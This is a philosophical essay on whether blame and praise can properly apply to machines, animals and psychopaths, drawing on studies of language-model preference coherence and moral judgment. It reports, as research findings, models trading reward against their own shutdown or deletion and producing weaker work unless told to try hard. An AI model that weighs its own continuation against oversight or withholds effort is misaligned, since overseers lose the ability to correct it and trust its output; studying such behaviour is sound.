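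Other features of blame and praise have a similar effect. People cannot observe motives, and they seldom ask why someone did the right thing. A man who helps a stranger in order to impress onlookers gets the same approval as a man who helps because the stranger is in trouble. People can also react only to past actions they have noticed. Fear of embarrassment may distract a person from the moral reason.

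A robot that reliably followed its society's moral rules would pass every test used in such practices. Gogoshin discusses such robots in the 2020 paper *Robots as Ideal Moral Agents per the Moral Responsibility System*. By the same standard, Gogoshin holds, adults who consistently break moral rules lack the capacity that makes someone responsible, even though everyone treats them as having it.

A defender of the reply can welcome all this, since it makes blame a form of conditioning for both humans and machines. But the argument can also count against blaming. If the perfect product of blame is a machine that never acts for a moral reason, then blame's effectiveness is poor evidence that it makes anyone morally better. Gogoshin's own proposals point this way. The 2021 paper calls for additional practices to cultivate moral autonomy, which means acting directly for moral reasons. By 2024,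 Gogoshin was calling the responsibility system "fundamentally flawed" and citing research on the harm it does. Gogoshin also simply assumed by then that AI systems cannot be responsible in the sense that involves desert.

The argument assumes that an adult wrongdoer without an excuse already knew the relevant reason, which is doubtful. The man at the bar knew he had promised to help his friend, but he may not have pictured his friend trying to get a sofa down three flights of stairs alone. An angry phone call could make him picture it. Gogoshin could answer that the description of the friend's struggle gives him the reason and the anger only accompanies it. That may be true if the man is calm, but if he is absorbed in a match, he might not listen to a calm description.

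### The most malleable being

A theory that bases responsibility only on influence may already imply that children are more responsible than adults, and applying it to machines makes the problem worse. Suppose a reproach lowers the chance that a career swindler will cheat his next customer from 90 percent to 88 percent, while a complaint lowers the chance that a language model will repeat an error in the same conversation from 60 percent to 5 percent. If the size of the drop measures responsibility, the model is more than 27 times as responsible as the swindler. The swindler could also escape blame by ceasing to care what anyone thinks of him.

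A defender can answer that how much blame is worth using depends on how easily the target can be influenced, and that a highly malleable being needs very little. One sentence is enough for the language model, while the swindler may need public exposure and a long quarrel with his family. This reverses the ranking in the easy cases, since the target that changes most readily gets the mildest blame. But the answer fails once nothing anyone says can move the swindler, because the theory then gives no reason to blame him for his own sake.

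His critics can still warn other people about him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to this answer that he would then deserve criticism only in the way a cracked mug does. Everyone benefits from knowing about the crack, but nobody thinks the mug is blameworthy.

The defender can also distinguish being easy to change from being easy to improve. A language model that drops a wrong answer after a complaint may also drop a right one, so the same malleability can make it worse. If responsibility depends on lasting improvement, the swindler's small change could count for more than the model's large one. The thermostat with the speech classifier is a harder case, because its set point drops by a degree after each reproach and stays there. The defender must accept that, until the bedroom gets too cold, the thermostat responds to blame better than most people do.

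Jefferson avoids this result by requiring blame to develop moral agency, which the classifier does not have, but that repairs the theory rather than accepting the result. A defender who accepts it has to treat the thermostat as something that responds very well to blame, though in only one respect.

### Whether "blame" comes to mean "correction"

If "blame" covers every way of correcting behavior, then the bookkeeper blames her spam filter when she marks 20 invoices as not spam, and a woman who turns up the heating blames the thermostat. The reply would also fail to explain why people do not blame thermostats, as it was meant to, because correction works on thermostats too.

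Jefferson raises a related objection, that Smart's account makes it hard to distinguish holding someone responsible from operant conditioning, which trains behavior through rewards and punishments. R. Jay Wallace similarly accused such theories of reducing blame to carrots and sticks. The example of the staff-planning program has the same weakness. Its users stop relying on it and buy another. Altehenger and Menges can point out that the program had priorities and departed from them, but the users' response still looks more like replacing a faulty product than blaming someone.

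A defender can answer that blame is the kind of correction that works by getting the target to register disapproval. Turning a dial does not do this, and the bookkeeper expresses no opinion of the filter by clicking. This definition excludes the ordinary thermostat and spam filter but includes the thermostat with the classifier. "Blame" keeps a definite meaning, though a wider one than most people would accept.

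Anger can have a place in this account if it helps improve behavior. Gogoshin suggests that authentic resentment may prevent future wrongdoing better than feigned resentment. Resentment could then be worth keeping among people, while a plain complaint is enough for a language model, and the only reason for the difference would be what works in each case.

Mason would still object that the usefulness of blame has no bearing on whether someone is responsible. The defender can agree, because a man's responsiveness to disapproval is also a fact about him, even when expressing disapproval would be unwise. But the defender cannot preserve desert, which Smart would have been glad to give up. Without it, a woman whose husband has lied to her for years would have the same kind of complaint against him as against a chatbot that gave her the wrong train time. The complaints would differ only in how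 much is at stake and in what response is likely to work.

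## Responsiveness to reasons

Defenders of forward-looking blame who want to treat a lying husband differently from a mistaken chatbot can require that whoever is blamed has a certain capacity. The best-known candidate is reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognize reasons for and against an action in an orderly pattern and to act on them. On this view, blame makes sense only for a being that can recognize a reason such as "you promised" and act on it.

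John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the standard version in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. Like Schlick and Smart, they wanted responsibility to be compatible with determinism, though they were not defending forward-looking blame. In *My Way Precis*, Fischer writes that our status as agents should not depend on "the subtle ruminations of theoretical physicists". He adds that practical reasoning and moral responsibility make humans deeply different from other animals, so he evidently expects that dogs will not count as responsible under the theory.

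### Receptivity, reactivity and ownership

Fischer and Ravizza hold that people control an action in the way responsibility requires only if it comes from their own "moderately reasons-responsive" mechanism. The mechanism is the process that produced the action, such as deliberation or habit. They examine the mechanism rather than the person because a man who normally deliberates well may still knock over a lamp during a seizure, which reasons cannot affect.

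Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, divide responsiveness into receptivity and reactivity. Receptivity means recognizing reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that an outsider who knew the person's values and beliefs could understand. In their example, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza, Eric sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but he would not see $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000 as one. He doesn't seem to grasp why the price matters, since whatever counts against paying $1,000 counts more against paying $5,000.

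Suppose his sister Ruth would buy a ticket at $300, hesitate at $700 and refuse at $1,000 or more. She would pay more if her son were playing and less if her rent were due. Anyone who knew about her son and her bank balance could predict most of this, so her pattern is orderly. It would still be orderly if she were a fanatic who would sell her car for a seat, because the pattern only has to make sense in light of her values. Small children are somewhere between Eric and Ruth. A four-year-old may see that she shouldn't grab her brother's truck but not that she shouldn't grab his cookie.

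Reactivity means acting on the reasons one recognizes, and Fischer and Ravizza set a much lower bar for it. The mechanism has to respond to a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. Coates and Swenson imagine Marcia, who is depressed and stays on her couch instead of picking up a friend at the airport as she promised. She knows her promise was a good reason to go, and that she has been failing her other friends too. She would have got up if her apartment had been on fire, or if a credible caller had offered her a million dollars to leave it. That is enough for reactivity, so she is responsible to some degree. Michael McKenna thinks one such situation is too few and requires somewhat more. But a very strict requirement would excuse everyone who knowingly does wrong.

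The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Suppose a surgeon secretly implants a device that makes a man weigh reasons as a clever embezzler would. He reasons coherently and acts on his reasoning, but that reasoning seems to be the surgeon's doing. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. Roughly, they come to see themselves as agents whose choices have effects, and as fair targets of other people's reactions to what they do. Most people do this gradually as they grow up.

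### Thermostats and spam filters

A thermostat responds in an orderly pattern. If it is set to 20 degrees, it heats the room at 19 degrees, at 18 and at 5, with no gaps like Eric's. But reasons are considerations for or against doing something, and other considerations can outweigh them. A person deciding whether to turn on the heat might consider the gas bill, an open window or the fact that nobody is home. The thermostat fails the condition because it responds only to temperature and cannot weigh anything else against it.

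The thermostat with the speech classifier does no better, because it cannot distinguish a fair complaint from an unfair one. Suppose its owner complains about wasted heat, forgetting that her feverish son needed a warm room. The set point drops just as it would after a justified complaint, because the device responds to her words and not to whether they give a reason to lower the heat.

A spam filter does better, because it combines features that point in opposite directions. Before the bookkeeper corrected her filter, the word "invoice" was eight times as common in spam as in good mail. Suppose the filter also checks whether the sender is in her address book, which is true of 30 percent of good messages and 1 percent of spam. If the filter starts from even odds and treats the two features as independent, the odds that an invoice from a known sender is spam are

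(0.40 / 0.05) × (0.01 / 0.30) ≈ 0.27,

which is a probability of about 0.21. The message reaches the inbox because the familiar sender outweighs the suspicious word. Real filters do this with thousands of features, so they can weigh one thing against another, which a thermostat can't.

The filter's output varies with these features, but it is doubtful that the filter treats them as reasons. An assistant who sorts the bookkeeper's mail by hand can respond differently. If a client phones to say that someone has hacked his account, the assistant will start to distrust messages from that address before a bad one arrives, because he knows why a familiar address was reassuring. The filter will keep treating the address as safe until someone changes its data or rules. The assistant can also apply what he has learned to other tasks, for instance by holding back a payment.

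These differences look like matters of degree, since engineers could link the filter to a list of hacked accounts and to the payment system. Some philosophers want a difference in kind. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes skeptical views that deny AI systems are moral agents, partly because they act merely in accordance with reasons and not for them. A cork that floats away from a sinking ship does what a passenger has reason to do, but it does not leave for that reason. It is difficult to explain what acting for a reason adds without setting a standard that many people would also fail to meet.

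### The cat in the burning building

Scarlett, a cat, rescued her five kittens from a burning building. She had burns all over her body and could not open her eyes, but she kept tending the kittens until she collapsed. In *In Praise of Animals*, Borchert and Dewey compare her with Angel, a human mother who ran back into her burning house for her third child. Nearly every Western philosopher would call Angel praiseworthy and deny that Scarlett was. Borchert and Dewey argue that accounts that base praise on acting for the right reasons cannot justify this difference.

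On these accounts, someone is praiseworthy for an act if and only if the act is right and the person did it for the reasons that make it right. One attraction of this idea is that it implies Huckleberry Finn deserves praise. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck has a chance to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery. He thinks he ought to do it, but he can't bring himself to and puts this down to weakness. A Kantian who thinks people deserve praise only for acts they believe are right must deny that Huck deserves it. Nomy Arpaly thinks he does, because he responded to Jim's humanity and to their friendship, which made it right to protect Jim.

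But Scarlett seems to qualify too. Rescuing her kittens was right because they would otherwise have burned, and that is also part of why she did it. Arpaly resists extending the account to animals. She doubts that a dog can grasp or track things like friendship or respect for persons, and she compares calling a dog vicious to calling it a philistine for not appreciating Mahler. Borchert and Dewey reply that cats and dogs can at least track pain, which matters morally. If animals can track fewer morally relevant things than people can, they can deserve praise for fewer acts, but there may still be some.

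A defender could require Scarlett to think of her kittens' pain as a moral reason, but that requirement would exclude Huck too. Borchert and Dewey find the same problem in attempts to tighten Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. Requiring a more demanding kind of receptivity would exclude some people along with the animals. So would a rule that people own a mechanism only if they have examined and endorsed it, because hardly anyone has done this, and Huck would disapprove of the mechanism that saved Jim.

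A defender may be able to escape this dilemma by requiring the general ability to judge acts right or wrong, without requiring people to use it correctly every time. Huck has this ability, which is why he can mistakenly think he is doing wrong. Scarlett presumably lacks it. Borchert and Dewey could ask why an ability that played no part in the rescue should affect whether she deserves praise for it. That is a good question about praise, but the ability matters more to blame, because blaming Scarlett for leaving a kitten behind would assume she could have seen that she ought to go back.

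Borchert and Dewey accept that some animals are praiseworthy. To make this easier to accept, they point out that it doesn't oblige anyone to praise the animals. Scarlett may have earned a medal even though there is no point in giving her one. Others can conclude instead that any account that makes cats praiseworthy is wrong. Borchert and Dewey admit that readers who are unmoved by Huck will probably do this.

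A forward-looking theorist who added reasons-responsiveness to exclude dogs will find it awkward to accept that some animals are praiseworthy. But accepting this doesn't commit the theorist to blaming Campbell's dog for stealing the chops. A being can deserve praise by responding to one good reason on one occasion, but it deserves blame only if it could have responded to the reason it ignored. The reason not to take the chops is that they are someone else's lunch, and the dog may respond only to the scolding it has learned to expect. A dog that keeps biting a crying child is a harder case, because dogs may well be able to respond to the child's pain.

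### Whether language models' choices form a pattern

A language model can list reasons on both sides of almost any question. Eric's case shows that recognizing a reason once is not enough for receptivity, so it matters whether a model's choices are coherent across cases. Researchers have tested this by giving models many forced choices.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented the options in both orders and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, less than 1 percent of the sampled triples formed cycles. Cycles were more common in smaller models, and the researchers concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

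Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a test much closer to the one Eric fails. They objected that fitting a ranking to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the real test is whether the ranking carries over to new cases. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed on a given ladder and comparison outcome if it chose each better version at least as often as every worse one.

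On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5 percent of the time. The lowest score was 10.1 percent, for a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the highest was 80.1 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned before answering. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time, much as Eric presumably knows that $5,000 is more than $1,000.

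Letting GPT-5.4 Nano reason first raised its score from 25.3 to 58.2 percent. Size made less difference. The medium-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning, which is evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim about scale. However, the test is strict, because a single dip anywhere on a ladder counts as failure. In 77.2 percent of cases, the choices showed a statistically significant trend across the ladder. Fischer and Ravizza require only an understandable pattern, and it is unclear how many people would pass the test.

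Models do well when the choice is simple. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. Every model got a perfect score for preferring investments that were plainly better, and scores for avoiding cyclic preferences ranged from 0.857 to 1. When the two options were identical, most models strongly favored one position on the list, which is harmless. Oddly, though, adding a third, plainly inferior investment changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two, even though an option that nobody should want gives no reason to reconsider the others.

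The task a question is part of can affect a model's answer more than the exact wording of the instructions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, posing the same questions on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. When Llama 3.3 70B compared countries, rephrasing the instructions made a significant difference in 10 percent of tests, and changing the task made one in 37 percent.

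In a second experiment, the models ranked 50 outcomes, including deaths averted and sums of money. Rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, so the broad order was stable. But 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The researchers also calculated the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest.

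A person who valued a life at twice as much money in a school essay as on Reddit would seem confused, but a model that did so might be writing what it expects the user to want. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in preference from changes in these expectations. Speechwriters also vary their arguments with the client, and this doesn't show that they can't recognize reasons. These models meet the receptivity condition where the differences between options are large. Where the differences are small, it is disputed whether their choices are orderly enough, and Fischer and Ravizza give no numerical threshold that would settle it.

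### Whether they act on the reasons they recognize

Language models easily meet Fischer and Ravizza's undemanding standard for reactivity. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had models play a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 for that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also carried a penalty such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, at one of eleven intensities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 3 when the threat of deletion was low and stopped once the threat reached about the middle of the scale, and one such switch is enough to show weak reactivity.

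The researchers drew a more negative conclusion. They tested eight models on six kinds of consequence, and only 5 of the 48 combinations showed a coherent trade-off, while 26 showed none. But a model that always takes the 3 points may be behaving consistently, giving no weight to its own shutdown. In nearly half of the combinations, the choices changed irregularly as the penalty grew, which is better evidence of disorder.

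McKenna's higher bar is harder to meet, because models sometimes work out what to do and then don't do it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes this as a "knowing-doing gap". In that paper, Gemma 2 27B chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. It calculated roughly correct values for the options but did not reliably choose the one with the highest value. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1 to 9.1 percent of items about cancer cases, models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but did not reflect it in their decisions. These models look a little like Marcia on her couch, though a model can mention a step without recognizing that it is the right one.

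The gap is larger when models are offered incentives. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of different animals. Rankings inferred from these choices predicted 94.4 percent of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary contest whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake compared 8,400 pairs of entries and preferred the one written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance.

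The models could have done better work, because entries written after a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8 percent of the time. So an outcome that a model prefers when asked may not give it a reason to write better. This is less damaging than it sounds, since a human translator who would rather save elephants than bees might not translate any better when elephants are at stake. The models were evidently sensitive to some consequences, because they did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, and those entries won only 40.5 percent of the time.

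Relying on what models say they prefer may be a mistake. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) finds that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences do. People's stated preferences can also be a poor guide to what they do.

### Whose mechanism it is

Ownership is the most disputed part of the condition. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models do not own their outputs as commitments and are not guided by reasons in producing them. A model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the system then usually picks one partly at random. Keshet denies that this process amounts to choice.

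*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) provides some evidence against the claim about guidance. Researchers had models move around simple grid worlds, inserted reasoning that the models had written for other decisions, and then forced them to act. The actions followed the inserted reasoning, so the written reasoning affects what a model does. Keshet could still reply that text can steer a system without the system understanding it as a reason.

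The claim about ownership is harder to answer, partly because one model may contain several sets of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models, presenting the options in both orders and using four wordings. In dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. Neither random noise around a single ranking nor changes in order and wording could explain such cycles. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better.

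If a model uses one ranking in one conversation and another in the next, it is unclear which one is its own. But not every model did this, since a single ranking was enough to account for Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas. People are often inconsistent too, and a man who is generous on Sunday and stingy on Monday is still responsible for what he does on both days.

Developers can also install preferences. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two different attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched each target. This resembles the surgeon's implant, although parents and schools also shape people's attitudes. Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether the model had come to see itself as an agent and a fair target of blame. A model's statement that it takes full responsibility is weak evidence of this, because developers could train it to write the opposite.

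A less demanding account of ownership might include language models. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, whom Borchert and Dewey cite with approval, think a desire is a person's own if it belongs to an unconscious learning system that plays certain roles in acting, feeling and thinking. A language model's preferences also come from learning and affect what it does, but it is an open question whether it feels anything. Even if a model owned its preferences, that would not be enough to meet Fischer and Ravizza's full condition, which also requires that some of the reasons it recognizes be moral ones. A model could choose investments in a perfectly orderly way without recognizing any moral reasons.

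## Sensitivity to moral considerations

If responsiveness to reasons in general covers too many systems, a defender of forward-looking blame can require sensitivity to moral reasons in particular. Moral sensitivity, also called normative competence, is the ability to detect moral considerations and be guided by them. An investor who moves her money from stocks to bonds as interest rates rise is responding to reasons, but this does not show whether she would care that a company she has invested in uses forced labor. Under the stricter condition, people can properly blame her for owning its shares only if she can see why the forced labor matters and act on that.

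### Knowing right from wrong

The philosopher Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to be a tyrant like his father. He imprisons and tortures his subjects. Nobody forces him to, and he approves of his own desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Wolf still thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. His childhood matters only because it had this effect, so a brother who had the same childhood but knew that torture is wrong would have no such excuse.

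Wolf holds that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, a condition that treats good and bad conduct differently. JoJo escapes blame if he could not have acted well, but a woman so honest that she could never steal still deserves praise. Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, is sympathetic to praising the honest woman but doubts that JoJo should escape blame. People with less moral ability behave badly more often, so under Wolf's condition the people whom others most need to hold responsible would count as less responsible. A man's inability to respond to any argument against racism might be a deep-seated vice rather than an excuse.

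R. Jay Wallace defends a similar condition on grounds of fairness. Blame can hurt, and it is unfair to inflict it on someone who had no real opportunity to avoid it. Wallace therefore requires that the person blamed have "the rational power to grasp and apply moral reasons" and the power to control their behavior accordingly. People can have these powers without always using them well, just as a fluent speaker of French sometimes makes mistakes.

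Neither of these arguments is forward-looking. Even if scolding JoJo would make him kinder, Wallace could still object that it was unfair. A theorist who justifies blame by its benefits therefore needs a different reason to adopt the condition.

### Vargas's test

Manuel Vargas provides one in his 2013 book *Building Better Beings*. If the purpose of blame is to develop moral agency, as he thinks, it makes sense to hold people to moral standards only if they can regulate their conduct by moral considerations. On his test, someone is a responsible agent, with respect to a type of moral consideration and in particular circumstances, if that person:

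1. has the basic equipment of an agent, such as beliefs, desires, intentions, the ability to work out means to an end, and a generally reliable idea of what actions lead to;
2. can detect considerations of that type, which means either noticing them now or noticing them in a suitable proportion of relevantly similar situations; and
3. can govern their own conduct by those considerations, which means either being motivated by them now or, in a suitable proportion of relevantly similar situations, noticing them, becoming motivated and acting successfully.

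Suppose Nora spends an evening with a friend who hardly speaks, and she fails to notice that he needs consoling. She would usually notice and ask him what was wrong. She had the ability to notice but did not use it, so he can properly blame her. Her brother, who has never been able to read anyone's mood, may not be a responsible agent in this respect, though he knows as well as anyone that he should not steal.

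The test's results depend on how "suitable" and "relevantly similar" are defined. If only identical situations counted as similar, and determinism were true, Nora would fail in all of them and nobody could be blameworthy. If a single success were enough, nearly everyone would pass. Vargas favors whatever standard would best help real people recognize and respond to moral considerations, which has led to doubts about whether the test adds anything independent of that goal.

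In *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, Holroyd emphasizes how much responsibility depends on circumstances in Vargas's account. Seeing that someone is upset, recognizing a right and arguing that one has a duty may involve different abilities. A stressful setting can impair one without affecting the others, so the same person can be a responsible agent at home but not at work. Holroyd prefers a view developed by Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, which also counts people as responsive to reasons that they could come to recognize through other people's expectations. McGeer and Pettit compare this responsiveness to an immune system, which can learn to fight new diseases.

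Vargas holds that infants and most non-human animals lack the faculties needed to grasp moral considerations. This also lets him explain why a homeowner can wholeheartedly blame a spiteful houseguest who scribbles on the wallpaper, but should give a toddler who does the same a half-hearted telling-off at most. On his account, wholehearted blame includes the judgment that its target is a responsible agent. The moral influence theory has trouble explaining the difference, because a severe telling-off might work just as well on the toddler.

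### The psychopath

Psychopaths show what moral sensitivity adds to reasons-responsiveness. Sinnott-Armstrong's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* lists some of the traits on the Hare checklist, a widely used clinical measure: superficial charm, pathological lying, manipulativeness, a grandiose view of oneself and impulsivity. As Ramirez points out in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, most psychopaths are not killers, and some lead outwardly successful lives. Vargas focuses on their apparent blindness to morality, describing them as unable to tell moral rules from conventions. They therefore see no difference in kind, on his account, between the ban on torturing babies and the limit on how many players a football team can field.

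A psychopathic con man who sells worthless pensions to widowers might ask for more from men with larger savings, avoid anyone whose son is a police officer, and leave town when an investigator starts making calls. Anyone who knew his aims could predict most of this, so he responds to reasons in an orderly pattern. But he never sees the fact that a widower will lose his house as a reason against a sale. He is a fit target of blame under a theory that requires only general responsiveness to reasons, but not under one that requires moral sensitivity. Fischer and Ravizza exclude him too, but only because they require a person to recognize some moral reasons.

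Suppose that a newspaper denounces the con man, his customers disappear, and he switches to selling honest insurance. Blame has improved his behavior, which is enough to justify it on Schlick's and Smart's accounts. But he learned only that fraud had stopped paying, much as a dog learns that stealing chops leads to a scolding. Vargas concludes that people ought not to blame psychopaths for harming others, because those who cannot feel shame or remorse are unlikely to take moral norms to heart. This exemption hardly benefits psychopaths because, as Williams says of Wallace's version, it excludes them from the moral community and leaves others to treat them as dangers to be managed.

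Many people will find it hard to tell the widowers that they cannot properly blame him. Neil Levy and David Shoemaker defend the exemption by arguing that a person who cannot understand a norm may fail to respect others but cannot show them the kind of disrespect that calls for blame. Attributionists disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that people can be blamed for actions that reflect their judgments or moral personality, whether or not they could have come to see that those actions were wrong.

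Real psychopaths may also understand more than Vargas supposes. The con man presumably knows that other people call fraud wrong, since he takes care to hide it. Some philosophers think this factual knowledge is enough for some responsibility. If they are right, psychopaths are a poor example of people without moral sensitivity, but someone who really lacked it would still raise the same problem.

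### Thin and thick readings

Grasping a moral consideration can be understood in two ways. On a thin reading, it is enough to be moved by something that is in fact morally relevant, such as another creature's pain. On a thick reading, one must also understand it as moral, for instance as a reason why hurting the creature would be wrong. Someone can meet the thin standard while thinking morality is nonsense, like a woman who gives away half her salary because she cannot bear to see people go hungry. Huck Finn also meets it when he protects Jim while believing that he ought to turn him in.

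Vargas adopts the thin reading. He says that detecting a moral consideration need not be conscious and can consist in a nagging feeling or a vague suspicion. This view is attractive because people often act well without thinking about morality.

But it also leads to the serious objection that Vargas lets back in the beings he meant to exclude. One of his examples of moral sensitivity is noticing that a quiet friend needs consoling, and many dog owners will say their dogs can do this. Children between 18 and 30 months old respond to distress by sharing toys, giving hugs or fetching an adult. Chimpanzees soothe friends who have lost a fight, and rats will free a caged companion and share food with it. If all of these count as morally sensitive, the critic argues, Vargas draws the line in the same place as the moral influence theory.

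The charge is right about the toddlers and rats, but it overstates how far Vargas's theory agrees with the moral influence theory. Vargas's test applies to one type of consideration at a time, so a rat could pass it for a companion's distress and for nothing else. Campbell's dog may well be sensitive to distress but not to who owns the chops it steals. Vargas can therefore exempt the dog from blame for its theft and the con man for his frauds, while the moral influence theory exempts neither. A dog or toddler that bites a crying child remains a harder case.

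The thin reading may also let in some machines, such as a filter that detects threatening messages and withholds them from their intended recipients. A threat is morally relevant, detection need not be conscious, and the filter acts on what it detects more reliably than most people would. Only Vargas's requirement that a responsible agent have beliefs, desires and intentions clearly excludes the filter, and how much that requirement excludes depends on what a desire is.

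A thick reading would exclude the rat and the filter, and probably the toddler, but the critic replies that it requires something blame cannot teach. Suppose one boy grows up in a society that condemns homosexuality and another in a society that condemns racism. Adults punish each boy whenever he breaks the norm. Each learns to suppress his impulses, comes to find them repulsive, and can say only that such things "just are" wrong. The second boy was lucky to absorb a correct norm, but he absorbed it just as unthinkingly. If this process did not make the first boy a moral agent, it is hard to see why it should have made the second boy one.

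The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that moral agency requires people to examine their convictions against the facts and their other convictions. If he is right, neither boy has made much progress toward moral agency, and scolding does not seem a promising way to help them. The critic concludes that the more understanding Vargas requires, the less plausible it is that praise and blame produce it.

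This argument assumes that blame has to create the understanding it requires. But blame might only get people to use an understanding they already have, as an angry phone call might for the man at the sports bar. A forward-looking theorist can then adopt the thick reading, but has to claim a smaller benefit for blame, which would remind people of what they know instead of making them better judges of right and wrong. It would still be an empirical question whether anger usually makes people reflect or just makes them defensive.

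A thick reading also does not have to be as demanding as Dworkin's. An eight-year-old might say that leaving a classmate out of a game was mean because he was sad and had done nothing to deserve it. She understands this as a moral reason, though she could not defend it against a clever opponent.

### The animal case in reverse

A rat responds to another rat's distress without having any concept of cruelty. A language model seems to have the concept, since it can write a good essay on cruelty, but it is doubtful whether anyone's distress matters to it. That makes it look a little like a psychopath, except that it can easily explain why torturing a baby is worse than fielding an extra player.

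*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that current models lack moral competence if it requires the capacity for evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. This definition cannot help decide who is responsible, because it already includes responsibility. The requirement of concern is more useful, but it is also the hardest to test.

The models may not even grasp moral concepts. The same overview describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, which is that a model might reach a sensible answer to a moral question either by reasoning about it or by reproducing patterns in its training data. One way to investigate this is to change morally irrelevant details of a case and see whether the answer stays the same.

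### Picking out what matters

Many tests of moral reasoning are easier for models because they use short stories in which nearly every detail matters. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), by Daniel Kilov, Seth Lazar and others, compared models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on familiar scenarios of this kind and on new ones that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details. The models had trouble identifying the relevant facts in the new scenarios.

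A year later, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each of 1,000 short cases about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, set in personal life, at work, in wider society and among outsiders. They then asked again with noise added, either an unrelated happy, sad or neutral story, irrelevant details, or an old chat about something else.

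To compare the lists, they used software that turns each text into a row of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar rows. A similarity score of 1 means that two rows point in exactly the same direction. On average, lists for unrelated cases scored 0.61, while lists for the clean and noisy versions of the same case scored between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. Noise often changed how many features a model listed but had much less effect on which ones. A much smaller model scored close to 0.61 in several conditions, so the method can detect failures.

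Kilov and colleagues admit that a model could do well by giving much the same vague list every time, without being sensitive to anything. The low scores for unrelated cases partly answer this worry, since a model that always listed "harm, honesty and respect" would have scored high there too. A more important limit is that the models only had to name the moral features, while Vargas also requires an agent to act on them.

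### From features to verdicts

Models' verdicts are less stable than their lists of moral considerations. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Small changes to the wording reversed 7.5 percent of the verdicts, but models disagreed with themselves 4 to 13 percent of the time even without such changes. Retelling the same events from another point of view reversed 24.3 percent. The choice of narrator should not determine who was wrong if the facts are the same, although a human reader might also trust a narrator more or less depending on how he tells the story.

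Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested models' decisions instead of their opinions. They put nine models in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, a model monitors an industrial plant where a chemical leak is developing, and its instructions are to wait for approval before intervening. In another, it works in technical support and must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer asks about a financial firm's data policies, and the model can either answer or follow its instructions to send a link. The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma that differed only in wording, combined them with five levels of stakes, and ran each combination 100 times.

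Changing a dilemma's wording but not its facts could almost completely reverse what a model did. In the worst case, the rate at which a model took a given action differed by 99 percentage points between two wordings. For eight of the nine models, the gap was over 50 points in at least one dilemma.

The models responded much more sensibly to the stakes. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma, raising the stakes either moved the decisions fairly steadily in one direction or made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96 percent of the time when the extra cost was trivial, and 2 percent of the time when it would take half of the customer's monthly pension. An agent sensitive to the customer's interests would behave this way.

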